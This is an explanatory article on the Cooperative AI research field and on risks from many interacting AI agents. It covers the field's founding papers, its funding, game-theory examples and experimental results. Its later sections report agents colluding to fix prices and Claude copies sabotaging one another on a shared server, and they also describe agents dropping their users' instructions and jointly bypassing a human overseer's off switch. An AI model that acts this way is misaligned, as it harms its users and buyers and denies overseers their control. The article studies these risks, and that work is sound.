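# The Cooperative AI research program and the risks of many interacting AI systems

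## What is Cooperative AI, and where did it come from?

Cooperative AI is a field of research on how people and AI systems can find and keep to arrangements that leave them all better off. It draws on machine learning, game theory, economics and political science, and covers cases from cars merging in traffic to software negotiating a contract for a firm. In this literature, an AI agent is an AI system that acts with some autonomy to pursue goals. Its principal is the person, firm or other body it acts for. A multi-agent system is any set of agents whose actions affect one another.

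Eight researchers, seven of them at the AI company DeepMind, named the field in 2020. Their paper, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), defined it as AI research that tries to help individuals, both humans and machines, improve their joint welfare. The definition covers tools, such as a translation program that lets two people reach a deal, as well as agents, such as a program that makes the deal on one person's behalf.

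They wanted a narrow definition because they feared that a vague one would cover "aligned AI", "trustworthy AI" and "beneficial AI" and end up meaning roughly "good AI". Under the narrow definition, one asks whether a set of agents in a given situation could reach an outcome that suits all of them better than the one they are heading for, and that question usually has an answer. The drawback is that the definition takes the agents' preferences as given and counts only the welfare of those taking part. Two burglars who learn to work well together have improved their joint welfare, and the definition ignores the harm to their victims.

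Taking preferences as given also separates the field from work on alignment, which here means getting an agent to act according to the values and preferences of its principal. Dafoe and colleagues call alignment a "vertical" problem, with a human above, a machine below, and the human's wishes taking priority. Cooperative AI deals with the "horizontal" problem between two or more principals who all have a claim to consideration. If two rival firms each had a perfectly aligned agent, both vertical problems would be solved, but the firms would still have to bargain, decide whom to believe, and stop each other from going back on the deal.

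### A shared water source

A small example shows why that can be hard. Two firms, A and B, draw water from the same source, and each lets an AI agent decide how much to draw. An agent can restrain itself or overdraw. In the table, A's payoff comes first and B's second.

| | B restrains | B overdraws |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A overdraws | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by overdrawing. If B overdraws, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by overdrawing. A gets more by overdrawing in both cases, so it overdraws whatever it expects B to do. B's position is the same, so B overdraws too, and each firm ends with 1 when each could have had 3. Neither agent has malfunctioned or misread its instructions. Game theorists call this structure the Prisoner's Dilemma.

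The outcome of 1 each is off the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Both players would gain by moving from 1 each to 3 each. The outcome of 3 each is on the frontier, but so are the two lopsided ones, since B can improve on 0 only if A gives up some of its 4. An outcome can therefore be on the frontier and still be unfair.

The water game is a mixed-motive setting because the parties' interests partly agree (both prefer 3 each to 1 each) and partly clash (each would most like to overdraw alone). Mixed-motive settings fall between common-interest settings, where whatever helps one party helps the other, and zero-sum settings such as chess, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss and there is nothing to cooperate about. The water game would become a common-interest setting if a single owner bought both firms and told both agents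 to maximise the combined total, so that the agents had one principal instead of two. The total is 6 if both restrain, 4 if one does and 2 if neither does, so each agent would do better to restrain whatever the other does.

Dafoe and colleagues argue that purely conflicting interests are rare. There are 144 distinct games with two players and two choices each, if games are distinguished only by how the players rank the outcomes, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. With a third player, two of the three can usually gain by joining forces, even if only against the third.

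Yet AI's most famous achievements with several players came in chess, Go, two-player poker and the video game StarCraft, all of them contests of pure conflict. Researchers had a good technical reason to focus on such contests, because in a two-player zero-sum game a computer can find a strategy with a guaranteed worst case, and the theory of what counts as playing well is tidy. But this focus left a gap in work on cooperation. In the paper's rough keyword analysis of citations, papers in machine learning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) gave around 10–15% of their citations of multi-agent work to games of pure conflict, compared with 2% for economics papers and 4% for other multi-agent research.

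As that last figure shows, the older multi-agent field had made the same mistake to a lesser degree. Computer scientists had been simulating interacting agents since the 1970s and designing automated markets, auctions and negotiations since the 1990s, and Sarit Kraus had urged them in 1997 to study mixed motives. Dafoe and colleagues, who do not claim to have discovered the subject, describe the new field as a bet that people who work on machine learning, negotiation, voting rules and international relations would make more progress by talking to one another about one problem. They also had a reason to hurry, because conventions and protocols that people adopt early, including bad ones, tend to stick.

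### Four capabilities

The paper describes four capabilities that agents would need to do better than 1 each, and uses self-driving cars as its running example.

Understanding means taking account of the world and of what others believe, want and are likely to do. A car needs to work out whether a pedestrian walking fast with a phone in hand has noticed it, and whether the driver beside it is trying to cross several lanes in a hurry. Communication means sharing information that others can interpret and have reason to trust, as when a car reads a police officer's wave or warns the cars behind it of debris on the road. Commitment means the ability to make promises others can rely on. Car B may be willing to let car A in only if A will keep crossing rather than stay in B's lane, so A needs a way to commit to moving on. Institutions are the rules, norms and organisations around the agents, such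 as congestion charges, or a navigation app that spreads traffic so that every driver gets home sooner.

The paper pairs the four with different games to show that they are not interchangeable. In some situations, a player is willing to cooperate and holds back only because it does not know what the other wants, so understanding alone solves the problem. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters do best by going after a stag together, but a hunter who tries it alone does worse than one who settles for a hare. Both may know this and still end up with hares. Talk helps here because a hunter who says "stag" and is believed does best by actually hunting the stag. Talk does much less in Chicken, where two drivers head for each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver may not believe the other's announcement "I'm going straight", but will believe it if the other visibly cannot turn the wheel.

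In the water game, understanding and communication do not help the agents cooperate. Both agents already know every payoff in the table. If A says it will restrain itself, B still does better by overdrawing, and A knows this.

### What commitment can do

A firm makes a credible commitment when it binds itself to a course of action and others believe it will follow through. If A commits to restrain unconditionally, B overdraws and gets 4, leaving A with nothing. But if A commits to restrain if and only if B does, B can either restrain and get 3 or overdraw and get 1. B therefore restrains, and both firms get 3. Dafoe and colleagues give this kind of conditional commitment as the solution to the Prisoner's Dilemma in general, and only one of the two players needs to be able to make it.

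Getting that power is the difficult part. Among people, the paper suggests, a party can rarely make a conditional commitment on its own. Most such commitments are contracts, which need everyone's consent and usually a court to enforce them. Reputation can also help, as can handing the decision to a trusted third party. With software, commitments can also rely on contracts that execute automatically and on tamper-proof hardware that lets others check what an agent will do or has done.

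Repeated interaction can also take the place of a contract. Suppose that after each round there is a probability *p* of another, and that each agent restrains itself until the other overdraws, then overdraws in every later round. If both keep restraining themselves, each gets 3 per round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − *p*). An agent that overdraws gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 4 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Restraint is at least as good whenever *p* is one third or more. However, this arrangement can break down if both agents know which round is the last. They then have no reason to restrain themselves in that round, and so none in the round before, and agents that reason well enough can follow that chain back to the start. In this case, better understanding reduces cooperation, as the paper points out.

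The same power of commitment permits extortion. Suppose B moves first and commits to overdraw unless A restrains and also pays B 1.5, in which case B will restrain. If A refuses, the best it can do is overdraw as well and get 1. If A gives in, it gets 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, which is more than 1, so A pays and B gets 4.5. Any demand below 2 would have worked. No water is wasted, the total is still 6, and the outcome is on the Pareto frontier once payments are possible.

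A is still better off than with no commitments at all, when both overdraw and each gets 1, because B has threatened only what it would have done anyway. But A can end up worse off if B has a more harmful option, such as fouling the source so that both firms get 0. B would never foul the water for its own sake, but it could bind itself to do so unless A restrains and pays 2.5. A would then have to choose between 0 and 0.5, both less than the 1 it would get if neither firm could commit.

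Dafoe and colleagues concede in general terms that commitment serves threats as well as promises. They list three kinds of downside. First, cooperation can harm outsiders, as when criminals trust each other more or firms that should compete agree on prices. Price-setting algorithms may collude in this way without explicit communication. Second, skills learned for cooperation can also be used for coercion. An agent that understands others well knows their weaknesses, and one that can tell honest messages from deceptive ones is better able to deceive. Third, cooperation often depends on coercion. A contract works because the parties have exposed themselves to punishment for breaking it, so it may not be possible to train agents to cooperate without also training them to coerce.

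They respond with the hypothesis that broad cooperative competence is beneficial, meaning that large and widely shared gains in the ability to cooperate tend to be good overall. Their first reason is nearly true by definition, since cooperation benefits those who cooperate and the harm to outsiders is a side effect. They also argue that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when everybody has them, as when two chess players both train harder, while gains in cooperative skill add up. Finally, they argue from history that larger cooperative structures, from multicellular organisms to states, have tended to outdo smaller and more parasitic ones.

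The cancelling argument looks the weakest of these. According to the paper, it holds best where coercion only moves wealth around, but the water game suggests that even there it needs care. If A and B can both bind themselves, and each commits at the same moment to overdraw unless the other pays, then neither pays and both are back at 1 instead of 3, even though their skills are equally matched. The historical argument is also weakened by the paper's view that competition between groups probably drove those same transitions. As a remedy, the paper tentatively suggests that researchers favour devices that need every party's consent, such as contracts, over devices that one party can use alone. That would help A, because B could still propose a bad deal but could no longer commit itself to refusing a better one.

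### From a paper to a foundation

In May 2021 six researchers, four of whom had written the earlier paper, made the case to a wider scientific audience in a *Nature* comment, "Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground". They argued that AI assistants and recommendation systems already deal with billions of people while understanding little about them, and that cooperative intelligence is unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research (University of Waterloo, *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature*, 2021).

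The comment also divided the field by who cooperates with whom. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who summarised it in his *Alignment Newsletter*, listed AI–AI cooperation, as when two programs play the card game Hanabi together; AI–human cooperation, in which a system has to work with a person and, where there are several people, understand their norms; and human–human cooperation, in which AI only helps, as translation software does. Shah thought human–human cooperation had the most room for improvement, and that the other two were almost special cases of it, with the AI standing in for a person who would have cooperated less well. The comment favoured multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by playing with and against each other, but Shah wondered whether fine-tuning a large language model on human judgments of what is cooperative might work better.

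The comment also announced a new charity, the Cooperative AI Foundation, which had an initial $15 million. On an early web page, the foundation named the source of the money as the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit. It now credits the commitment to Macroscopic Ventures. The field's founders, funders and AI companies form a small, overlapping circle. The foundation's trustees in 2026 include Allan Dafoe and Thore Graepel of Google DeepMind, who both co-wrote the two founding papers; Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who signed the comment; Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister; and Jesse Clifton, who works for Macroscopic Ventures.

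The Cooperative AI Foundation's grants follow the 2020 programme fairly closely. The foundation gave $500,000 to Vincent Conitzer's lab at Carnegie Mellon University for work on the decision theory and game theory of advanced agents, and the same amount to a Stanford team that studies how people judge whether an agent is helping or hindering. It paid for a 2023 contest in which 117 teams entered agents that had to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. It also funded Shah's alternative, with $450,000 for research on how language models negotiate and cooperate. Its new grants in 2024 totalled £657,000, according to *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*.

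The Foundation also supports doctoral students. It chose 16 fellows for 2025 and 14 for 2026. Its *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports 240 applications for the second round, up 35%. One of the new fellows will study how agents coordinate covertly, an undesirable form of cooperation.

The mission has shifted in the same direction. It was originally to "improve the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI". That wording remains, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's job advertisement, *Chief Executive Officer* (2026), adds the aim of being able to "understand and control the extent to which those AI systems cooperate". According to the advertisement, the Foundation's idea of what cooperative AI means may also have to change. *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (Fernández Ashman, 2026) reports that the job went to Brigit Goebelbecker of the UK's AI Security Institute, with a start date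 of October 2026.

By then the field had attracted larger backers. On 11 June 2026 Google DeepMind announced a call for research proposals worth up to $10 million in *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026). Its partners in the call are the Foundation, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), with support from Google.org, Google's charitable arm. That maximum is two thirds of the Foundation's founding commitment. The call will fund realistic test environments, research on how networks of agents behave, stress tests of the systems that handle agents' identity, reputation and commitments, and ways to monitor and control agents once they are in use. Each grant is worth up to $1 million over one or two years, and awards are due in autumn 2026.

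The reasons for the call differ in tone from those of 2020. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* says that most of today's multi-agent systems are teams working for a single principal, which makes cooperation easier. But it predicts that agents with different principals will interact more and more often. It cites a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond, the Foundation's research director, and colleagues for the view that making each agent safe and aligned on its own will not be enough.

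## How can AI systems that each serve their users well still cause harm together?

Each water firm had an agent that did what its owner wanted, yet each firm ended with 1 when it could have had 3. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue from cases like this that aligning every agent with its own principal does not make the whole system safe. In their strongest wording, even capable, aligned agents with nearly identical objectives "may end up producing arbitrarily disastrous outcomes".

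*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* leaves out risks that would arise in much the same way with a single AI system, including the problem of alignment itself, and focuses mainly on technical mechanisms. By its own account, it also almost entirely neglects the upsides of having many agents, such as less concentrated control of AI and more evenly spread benefits. It therefore catalogues what can go wrong, but cannot settle whether a world of many agents would be better or worse than the alternatives. A note on authorship says that the 44 listed authors do not necessarily endorse every claim.

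### Three kinds of failure

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether the rest of us want them to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents that share a goal fail to cooperate when they should. Conflict occurs when agents whose goals partly clash fail to cooperate when they should. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate and we don't want them to.

Driving is the standard example of miscoordination. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road will pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. If one learned to drive in Britain and the other in France, they collide, although each follows a good rule. Testing either driver alone would not reveal the danger. People rarely share a goal completely (two footballers on one team both want to win, but each would also like to score), whereas software agents can share one exactly, most obviously when a single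 principal assigns several of them to one job.

Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" more broadly than most people do, to mean any outcome of a mixed-motive setting that is off the Pareto frontier. This includes wars and lawsuits, but also an overfished lake and the outcome of the water game in which each player gets 1, where nobody attacked anybody. One of their examples is an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so its user can choose later and cancel the rest. This serves the user well, and people could always have done it themselves, but it was too much bother.

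The water game's payoffs can also describe collusion. In this version, A and B sell the same product. Restraint means keeping the price high, and overdrawing means undercutting the other seller. The outcome now also affects their customers, who had no counterpart in the water game.

| | Each seller gains | Buyers gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep prices high | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Both undercut | 1 | 8 | 10 |

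If the sellers cooperate, they gain 4 between them and the buyers lose 6, so the total falls from 10 to 8. The agents' incentives are the same as before, so whatever would have helped them save water, such as repeated dealings or conditional promises, now helps them overcharge. Hammond and colleagues point out that pricing agents can learn to do this without their developers intending it, because it is profitable.

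More capable AI should affect the three failures differently. Two drivers who can talk can coordinate easily, since one can announce "left" and the other can follow, and neither has any reason to lie. Hammond and colleagues therefore expect miscoordination to become less of a problem, except where agents have no time to talk. Talking does not help in the water game, and a more capable agent may find more water to take. More capable sellers may be better at keeping prices high and at hiding how they do it. In both cases the agents' goals conflict with what people want, so greater capability may make things worse. But Hammond and colleagues note that AI systems could also help by finding compromises, monitoring agreements and mediating.

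### How the failures come about

Hammond and colleagues list seven risk factors, or mechanisms that can lead to any of the three failures. The factors are information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency, and multi-agent security. They do not claim that the list is complete or that the categories are separate. As the water game showed, agents can use commitment to back threats as well as promises. Multi-agent security covers attacks by several agents acting together and attacks on the agents themselves.

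Private information can prevent a deal that would benefit both sides. Suppose firm A could sell firm B a day's supply of water. The water is worth 4 to A and either 6 or 10 to B, with equal probability, and only B knows which. Any price between 4 and 6 would benefit both firms. If A's agent asks for just under 6, B always accepts and A gains almost 2. If it asks for just under 10, B accepts half the time and A gains almost 3 on average. An agent that serves A well therefore asks for the higher price, and half the time there is no sale. B cannot prevent this by saying that the water is worth only 6 to it, because it would say the same if the water were worth 10.

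Hammond and colleagues trace failures as different as lost sales and avoidable wars to this trade-off. They do not expect smarter agents to solve it by default, because it stems from the agents' motives rather than a lack of skill. Software agents may be able to avoid the problem in a way that people mostly can't, by proving private information, perhaps by opening their code to inspection. If B's agent could prove what the water was worth to B, it would do so whenever the value was 6. A could then infer from silence that the value was 10 and set its price to match, and every sale would go through. Work on such methods was still largely theoretical in 2025.

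Agents in a network also pass on one another's mistakes. An assistant that gets one fact in twenty wrong may be good enough for its user. But if eight such assistants each rewrite the previous one's summary, and none corrects earlier errors, about two thirds of the facts are still correct at the end (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66).

Shared models add the risk of correlated failure, in which many agents fail in the same way at once. Training a leading model costs so much that few companies do it, so many agents may run on a handful of models. Suppose that ten firms each use an agent that fails on one day in a hundred. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail on a given day is one in 10²⁰. If all ten run on one model and the same events make them all fail together, the chance is one in a hundred. Each agent is equally reliable in both cases, so testing a single agent would not reveal the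 difference. This is one reason Will Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), recommends running a monitor on a different model from the agents it watches, ideally one from another family.

Similarity can also help agents cooperate. An agent in the water game that knows it faces a copy of itself might reason that the copy will choose whatever it chooses. The only possible results are then 3 each or 1 each, so it restrains itself. Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. If it is, the same reasoning would also help two copies keep prices high.

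Selection pressures affect which agents are in use. Training favours some behaviours, and developers and customers then keep the agents that do well and drop the rest. The outcome depends heavily on what counts as doing well. Suppose each water firm replaces its agent whenever the rival's agent has earned more. Whether an agent is kept then depends on the difference between the two payoffs, which is 0 if both restrain or both overdraw, and 4 in favour of an agent that overdraws alone. This makes the game zero-sum, like chess, because one agent can get ahead only if the other falls behind.

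Repeating the game no longer helps either, because an agent that breaks the arrangement now gains 4 and loses nothing afterwards, however long the game lasts. Hammond and colleagues say that agents could become aggressive or spiteful through selection on relative performance. Training on human data could have the same effect, because people often mistake a negotiation for a zero-sum contest and models can learn to do the same. This mechanism fits the overall argument imperfectly, because an agent that cares about beating its rival is not fully aligned with an owner who wants profit.

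Destabilising feedback arises when agents react to one another's reactions. In 2011 two simple pricing programs on Amazon, each responding to the other, raised the price of a biology textbook to $24 million. Two rules that each look sensible can produce this kind of result. Suppose one seller always charges 2% less than its rival to win the sale, and the other always charges 30% more because it trusts its better reputation. Each round multiplies the price by 0.98 × 1.3, or about 1.27, so a $50 book passes $24 million in 55 rounds.

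According to Hammond and colleagues, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes during the flash crash of 6 May 2010, while trading volume rose to almost eight times its level at the same hour the day before. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Can High-Frequency Trading Drive the Stock Market Off a Cliff?* gives the time as 30 minutes. It also reports that official investigators found that a single large sell order set off the crash and that high-frequency trading (very fast automated buying and selling) played a part afterwards.

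Later research placed even less blame on the fast traders. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examined transaction records from the day of the crash and the three days before, in the futures market where a large automated program had been selling. It found that high-frequency traders did not change how they traded as prices fell. Hammond and colleagues conclude from such work that the trading algorithms contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market, but did not cause it.

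That finding supports their argument because the programs added to the fall while behaving much as they had on calmer days. But these programs were simple, so the case provides little evidence about agents that can reason about what is happening. It shows more clearly that speed was a problem, because people could not follow events in time and a temporary halt in trading gave them a chance to catch up. Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could require similar pauses in other systems where agents adapt to one another quickly.

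### When a group behaves like an agent

Emergent agency, the most speculative of the seven factors, occurs when a group has abilities or goals that none of its members has. Hammond and colleagues count a system as having a goal if assuming so helps to predict what it does. In this sense, a termite colony has the goal of building a mound, although a single termite cannot build one and it would be odd to say that it wants to. In one of their hypothetical cases, moderation bots on a social network each try only to increase engagement or filter out unpopular content, but together they steadily push users' political views in one direction.

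Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, define the idea mathematically. Roughly, they count a group as one agent when a simpler causal model with one decision-maker and one goal accurately describes what the group does. Their example is actor-critic learning, a common training method. The actor is trained to choose actions that the critic rates highly, and the critic is trained only to make its ratings match the actual rewards. Together they behave like a single agent that aims at reward, even though neither part does so on its own.

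Engineers build actor-critic systems for this purpose, so the example shows that group goals are possible but not that they are dangerous. Emergent agency is the only one of the seven factors without a case study, because Hammond and colleagues knew of no examples of collective agency that involved advanced AI agents or posed an obvious risk. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which announced the work in February 2025, said that most of the dynamics it describes had not yet emerged. By August 2026, Anderson believed that several incidents had borne out the warning about dangerous group capabilities and goals, but called parts of that interpretation speculative.

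### Two agents and an off switch

A group can also lack a good property that every member has. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves this for corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off.

The first case has one agent and one human overseer. The agent can act, wait for approval, or switch itself off. It is unsure how much the action is worth to the human, and its belief is a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. The overseer knows the true value but sometimes chooses badly, and *β* measures how prone to error the overseer is. If the overseer never made mistakes, the agent would lose nothing by waiting, because the overseer would block only harmful actions. A fallible overseer may also block a good action or approve a bad one. The agent then prefers to wait only if *μ* lies between −*σ*²/2*β* and *σ*²/2*β*,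 so it has to be unsure enough of its own judgment. With *σ* and *β* both equal to 1, the limits are −0.5 and 0.5.

Now suppose a firm has two agents, each in charge of one advertising campaign, and one marketing manager who can stop either campaign. Each agent expects that, if run alone, its own campaign would gain 0.48 and the other's would lose 0.48. Since 0.48 is below the limit, each agent would wait for the manager if the other had switched itself off. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the result is 0.4 times the value of the first plus 0.6 times the value of the second. The table shows what each agent expects, with agent 1 first. It leaves out switching off, which is worse for either agent in all these cases.

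| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

In both columns, agent 1 does better by acting than by waiting. If agent 1 acts, agent 2 also does better by acting, since it expects 0.10 rather than 0.03. Both therefore launch without asking the manager, and each expects a worse result than if both had waited. Each acts because waiting would leave the manager free to run only the other campaign, which the waiting agent expects to do harm.

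The proof requires only that some such cases exist, and its model is restrictive. It has one overseer and two agents, who share a true payoff but have different beliefs about it. Each agent knows what the other believes, but they choose at the same moment and cannot talk. In the example, both agents are also very close to the point where they would stop waiting even on their own. The problem disappears when the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values, and any number of agents that would each wait alone will then also wait together. Agrawal and colleagues consider this the exception, and report finding the failure under many other ways of combining the values.

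In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues used an example with two principals. Two nations' cyber-defence agents detect a threat, and each gets 6 if both wait for their governments and 3 if both act at once. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the one that waits gets 2. Both waiting and both acting are stable, because neither agent gains by switching alone. As in the Stag Hunt, each agent's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so communication might be enough to prevent the harm.

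### How much follows from game theory alone?

If alignment means serving one's own principal, game theory alone shows that alignment is not enough for good outcomes. The water game is a counterexample, and it would work just as well with human managers in place of the agents. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) analyzes what would be enough by dividing the problem into control, between a principal and its agent, and cooperation, among them all. It then divides each of these into alignment and capabilities. According to its proofs, these four together are necessary and sufficient for good outcomes.

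But this conclusion depends on the definition of "alignment", which some writers take to require that an AI system do good in general. Suppose each water agent values the other firm's payoff at a fraction *w* of its own firm's. If the other agent restrains itself, the agent compares 3 + 3*w* for restraint with 4 for overdrawing. If the other agent overdraws, it compares 4*w* for restraint with 1 + *w* for overdrawing. Restraint is better in both cases once *w* is more than one third, so a moderate regard for the other firm removes the dilemma. Between two sellers, however, the same regard would keep prices high unless the agents also cared about the buyers. And a firm whose agent is considerate gets 0 if its rival's agent is not, so the firm has a reason to choose a different agent.

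Theory is much less informative about how often aligned agents will cause harm together, or how much. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that alignment does not carry over from individuals to groups, but concedes that the studies it cites use different notions of alignment and that none shows the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, for instance, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the ethical decline they found in teams to the division of work, because agents that saw only a narrow part of the task dropped the wider ethical constraints. They conclude that alignment does not carry over "by default", so a better design might change the result.

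*Artificial Organisations* (2026) argues that designers can make a group of AI agents behave reliably, even though its individual members do not, by controlling what information each agent sees. Human organisations similarly divide duties so that they do not have to rely on every employee being devoted to the common goal.

This is a reason to be less pessimistic than Hammond and colleagues, and it applies best where one organisation runs all the agents. That organisation can mix models, slow the agents down, let them communicate, or stop scoring them against each other. The two water firms' agents have no common designer. Hammond and colleagues observe that remedies that require every agent to use the same learning method, or that change the agents' objectives, are unlikely to help when self-interested companies develop the agents independently. Rival firms would need a contract, a regulator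 or some other institution that both accept.

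## What have experiments and real incidents shown?

Hammond and colleagues supported their 2025 warnings with thirteen case studies, drawn from past events, other people's research and new experiments. In one new experiment on miscoordination, they trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on the American practice of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on the Indian practice of pulling over to the left. When the two were put together in simulated traffic, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs. Copies without this training failed in 2 of 40. The result shows how badly coordination can fail when conventions differ. It doesn't show how often they will differ, because the researchers created the conflict themselves.

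For conflict, the main evidence came from GovSim, a 2024 simulation that resembles the water game but has more players and many rounds. Language-model agents fish in a shared lake, graze animals on common land or run factories that pollute the same environment, and the resource collapses if they overuse it. The best of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs. Nobody designed the agents to fail this way, but the models are now more than two years old.

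### Petrol stations in Germany

The evidence on collusion came from German petrol stations, where pricing software that learns from data became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that margins, the gap between a station's prices and its costs, rose only at stations that had local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software.

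Hammond and colleagues used an early version of the study, which put the increase at 9% for stations with competitors and 28% in two-station markets where both adopted algorithmic pricing. Clark and Ershov (2023), who co-wrote the study, give higher, later figures in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They put the increase at about 15% on average, and almost 40% in markets of two or three stations where all adopted, compared with similar markets where none did.

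If the software had raised margins without weakening competition, by predicting demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too. The researchers also found that where all stations had adopted the software, a station became more likely to match a rival's price cut at once, but no more likely to follow a price rise. A seller that expects rivals to respond immediately gains little by undercutting them, just as a water firm gains little by overdrawing if the other firm will retaliate.

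However, no public record shows which stations use the software. The researchers inferred it from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more price changes per day or faster reactions to rivals, and counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four signs appeared within four weeks. About a fifth of stations qualified. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence that any software firm or petrol brand behaved anticompetitively. They also could not tell whether competing stations had bought the same program, in which case the supplier might have coordinated their prices.

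Since 1 April 2026, German petrol stations have been allowed to raise prices only once a day, at noon, though they can cut them at any time. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (2026), the first evaluation of the rule, finds that average margins on petrol rose by 5–6 cents a litre. Rules that make rivals easier to predict may therefore also raise margins, whatever software the stations use.

### Three agents on one server

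Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes tests on much newer models, all versions of the company's own Claude. In one test, three copies of the same model each had to rewrite a program on a shared server in a different programming language. The three tasks were incompatible, and no agent knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran the test 120 times for each model, for four hours each time.

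With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down one another's programs, disguised their own software as a rival's and locked one another out of the server. Some runs ended by force, some ended when all but one agent gave up, some ended in a truce, and the rest were never settled. Most runs with the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or stayed unsettled. With Mythos 5, the most capable model tested, 98% of runs ended in a truce.

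That figure slightly overstates how well Mythos 5 did, because in some of its runs one agent won by force before giving back what it had taken. A truce among agents also may not be what their users want. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language made the program fastest, and the losers dropped their users' instructions. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, had privately noted that such a contest would probably favour it. Many other truces ended with a request for a human to step in, which seems better, since only the users could say which language they wanted.

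The test also imperfectly illustrates the argument that well-aligned agents can do harm together, because these agents followed their instructions too literally. Few users who ask for a program in Rust would want their agent to sabotage a colleague's work to get it. Such literalness is a failure of alignment even in a single agent, although here it emerged only because other agents were present. Anthropic based the test on behaviour it had seen in real use.

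### Sellers who fix prices

Anthropic also put three to eight agents in a market where each paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. In theory, sellers of identical goods should undercut one another until almost no profit is left. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and agreed on minimum prices by round 3. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents watched the public price list and matched one another to the penny.

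An independent study found collusion less reliably. In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) simulated 15 kinds of group failure. One simulation was a market in which three sellers, whose goods cost them 10 each, could message one another. The researchers counted a run as collusive if prices climbed over ten rounds or stayed at 15 or more. One run out of five was collusive when the agents were simply told to maximise profit, none when they were also advised to value long-term returns, and three when the instructions also gave them a patient, long-term personality.

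Huang and colleagues suggest that personality and capability affect how often agents collude, but five runs per version are too few to show this. Three of the last ten runs were collusive, all in the second group of five. That would happen by chance one time in twelve even if the added personality made no difference. The study does show that agents can collude when their instructions don't mention collusion, though they don't always do so.

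Another simulation by Huang and colleagues shows how hard it can be to say what counts as harm. Three agents, A, B and C, queued for cheap computer time to do a two-stage job, and an agent that finished a stage could move one other agent to the front. In four of six trials A moved C up, sometimes describing C as an ally, but it never moved B up. When such favours were free, A and C tended to use up the cheap time between them, and B could not finish. The researchers call this monopolisation. But under the simulation's rules, without any favours all three agents would have completed the first stage and none could have afforded the second. The alliance let two jobs get done instead of none, while B missed out on the first stage and the payment for it. When the researchers charged $80 for each favour, the alliance broke up after A had finished.

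### When copies think alike

Copies of one model often make the same choice even when they have many options. In one of Anthropic's tests, 18 of 30 agents starting work on a game gave their branch of the code the same name. In another, agents free to write any story repeatedly chose the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

It is harmless for agents to make the same choice unless that choice is a bad one. Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a system that could handle only a limited number, and gave them no other way to coordinate. Each agent set up programs that asked for a turn up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. An agent might have gained by asking more often if the others had not done the same.

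Being similar did not lead agents to cooperate in Anthropic's repeated version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents could talk and all settled on the same strategy, but they all defected at the same time and lost much of their reward. Some decision theorists think that copies have reason to cooperate with each other. The result does not refute this theory, which is about how an agent ought to reason, but it does show that copies can't be counted on to reason that way.

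### Groups that know more than they use

Agents with a common goal can fail because they do not pool what they know. Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates. All four know the same two good things about the first candidate, and each also knows a different good thing about the second. Each agent alone has more reason to choose the first candidate, although together they know four good things about the second and only two about the first.

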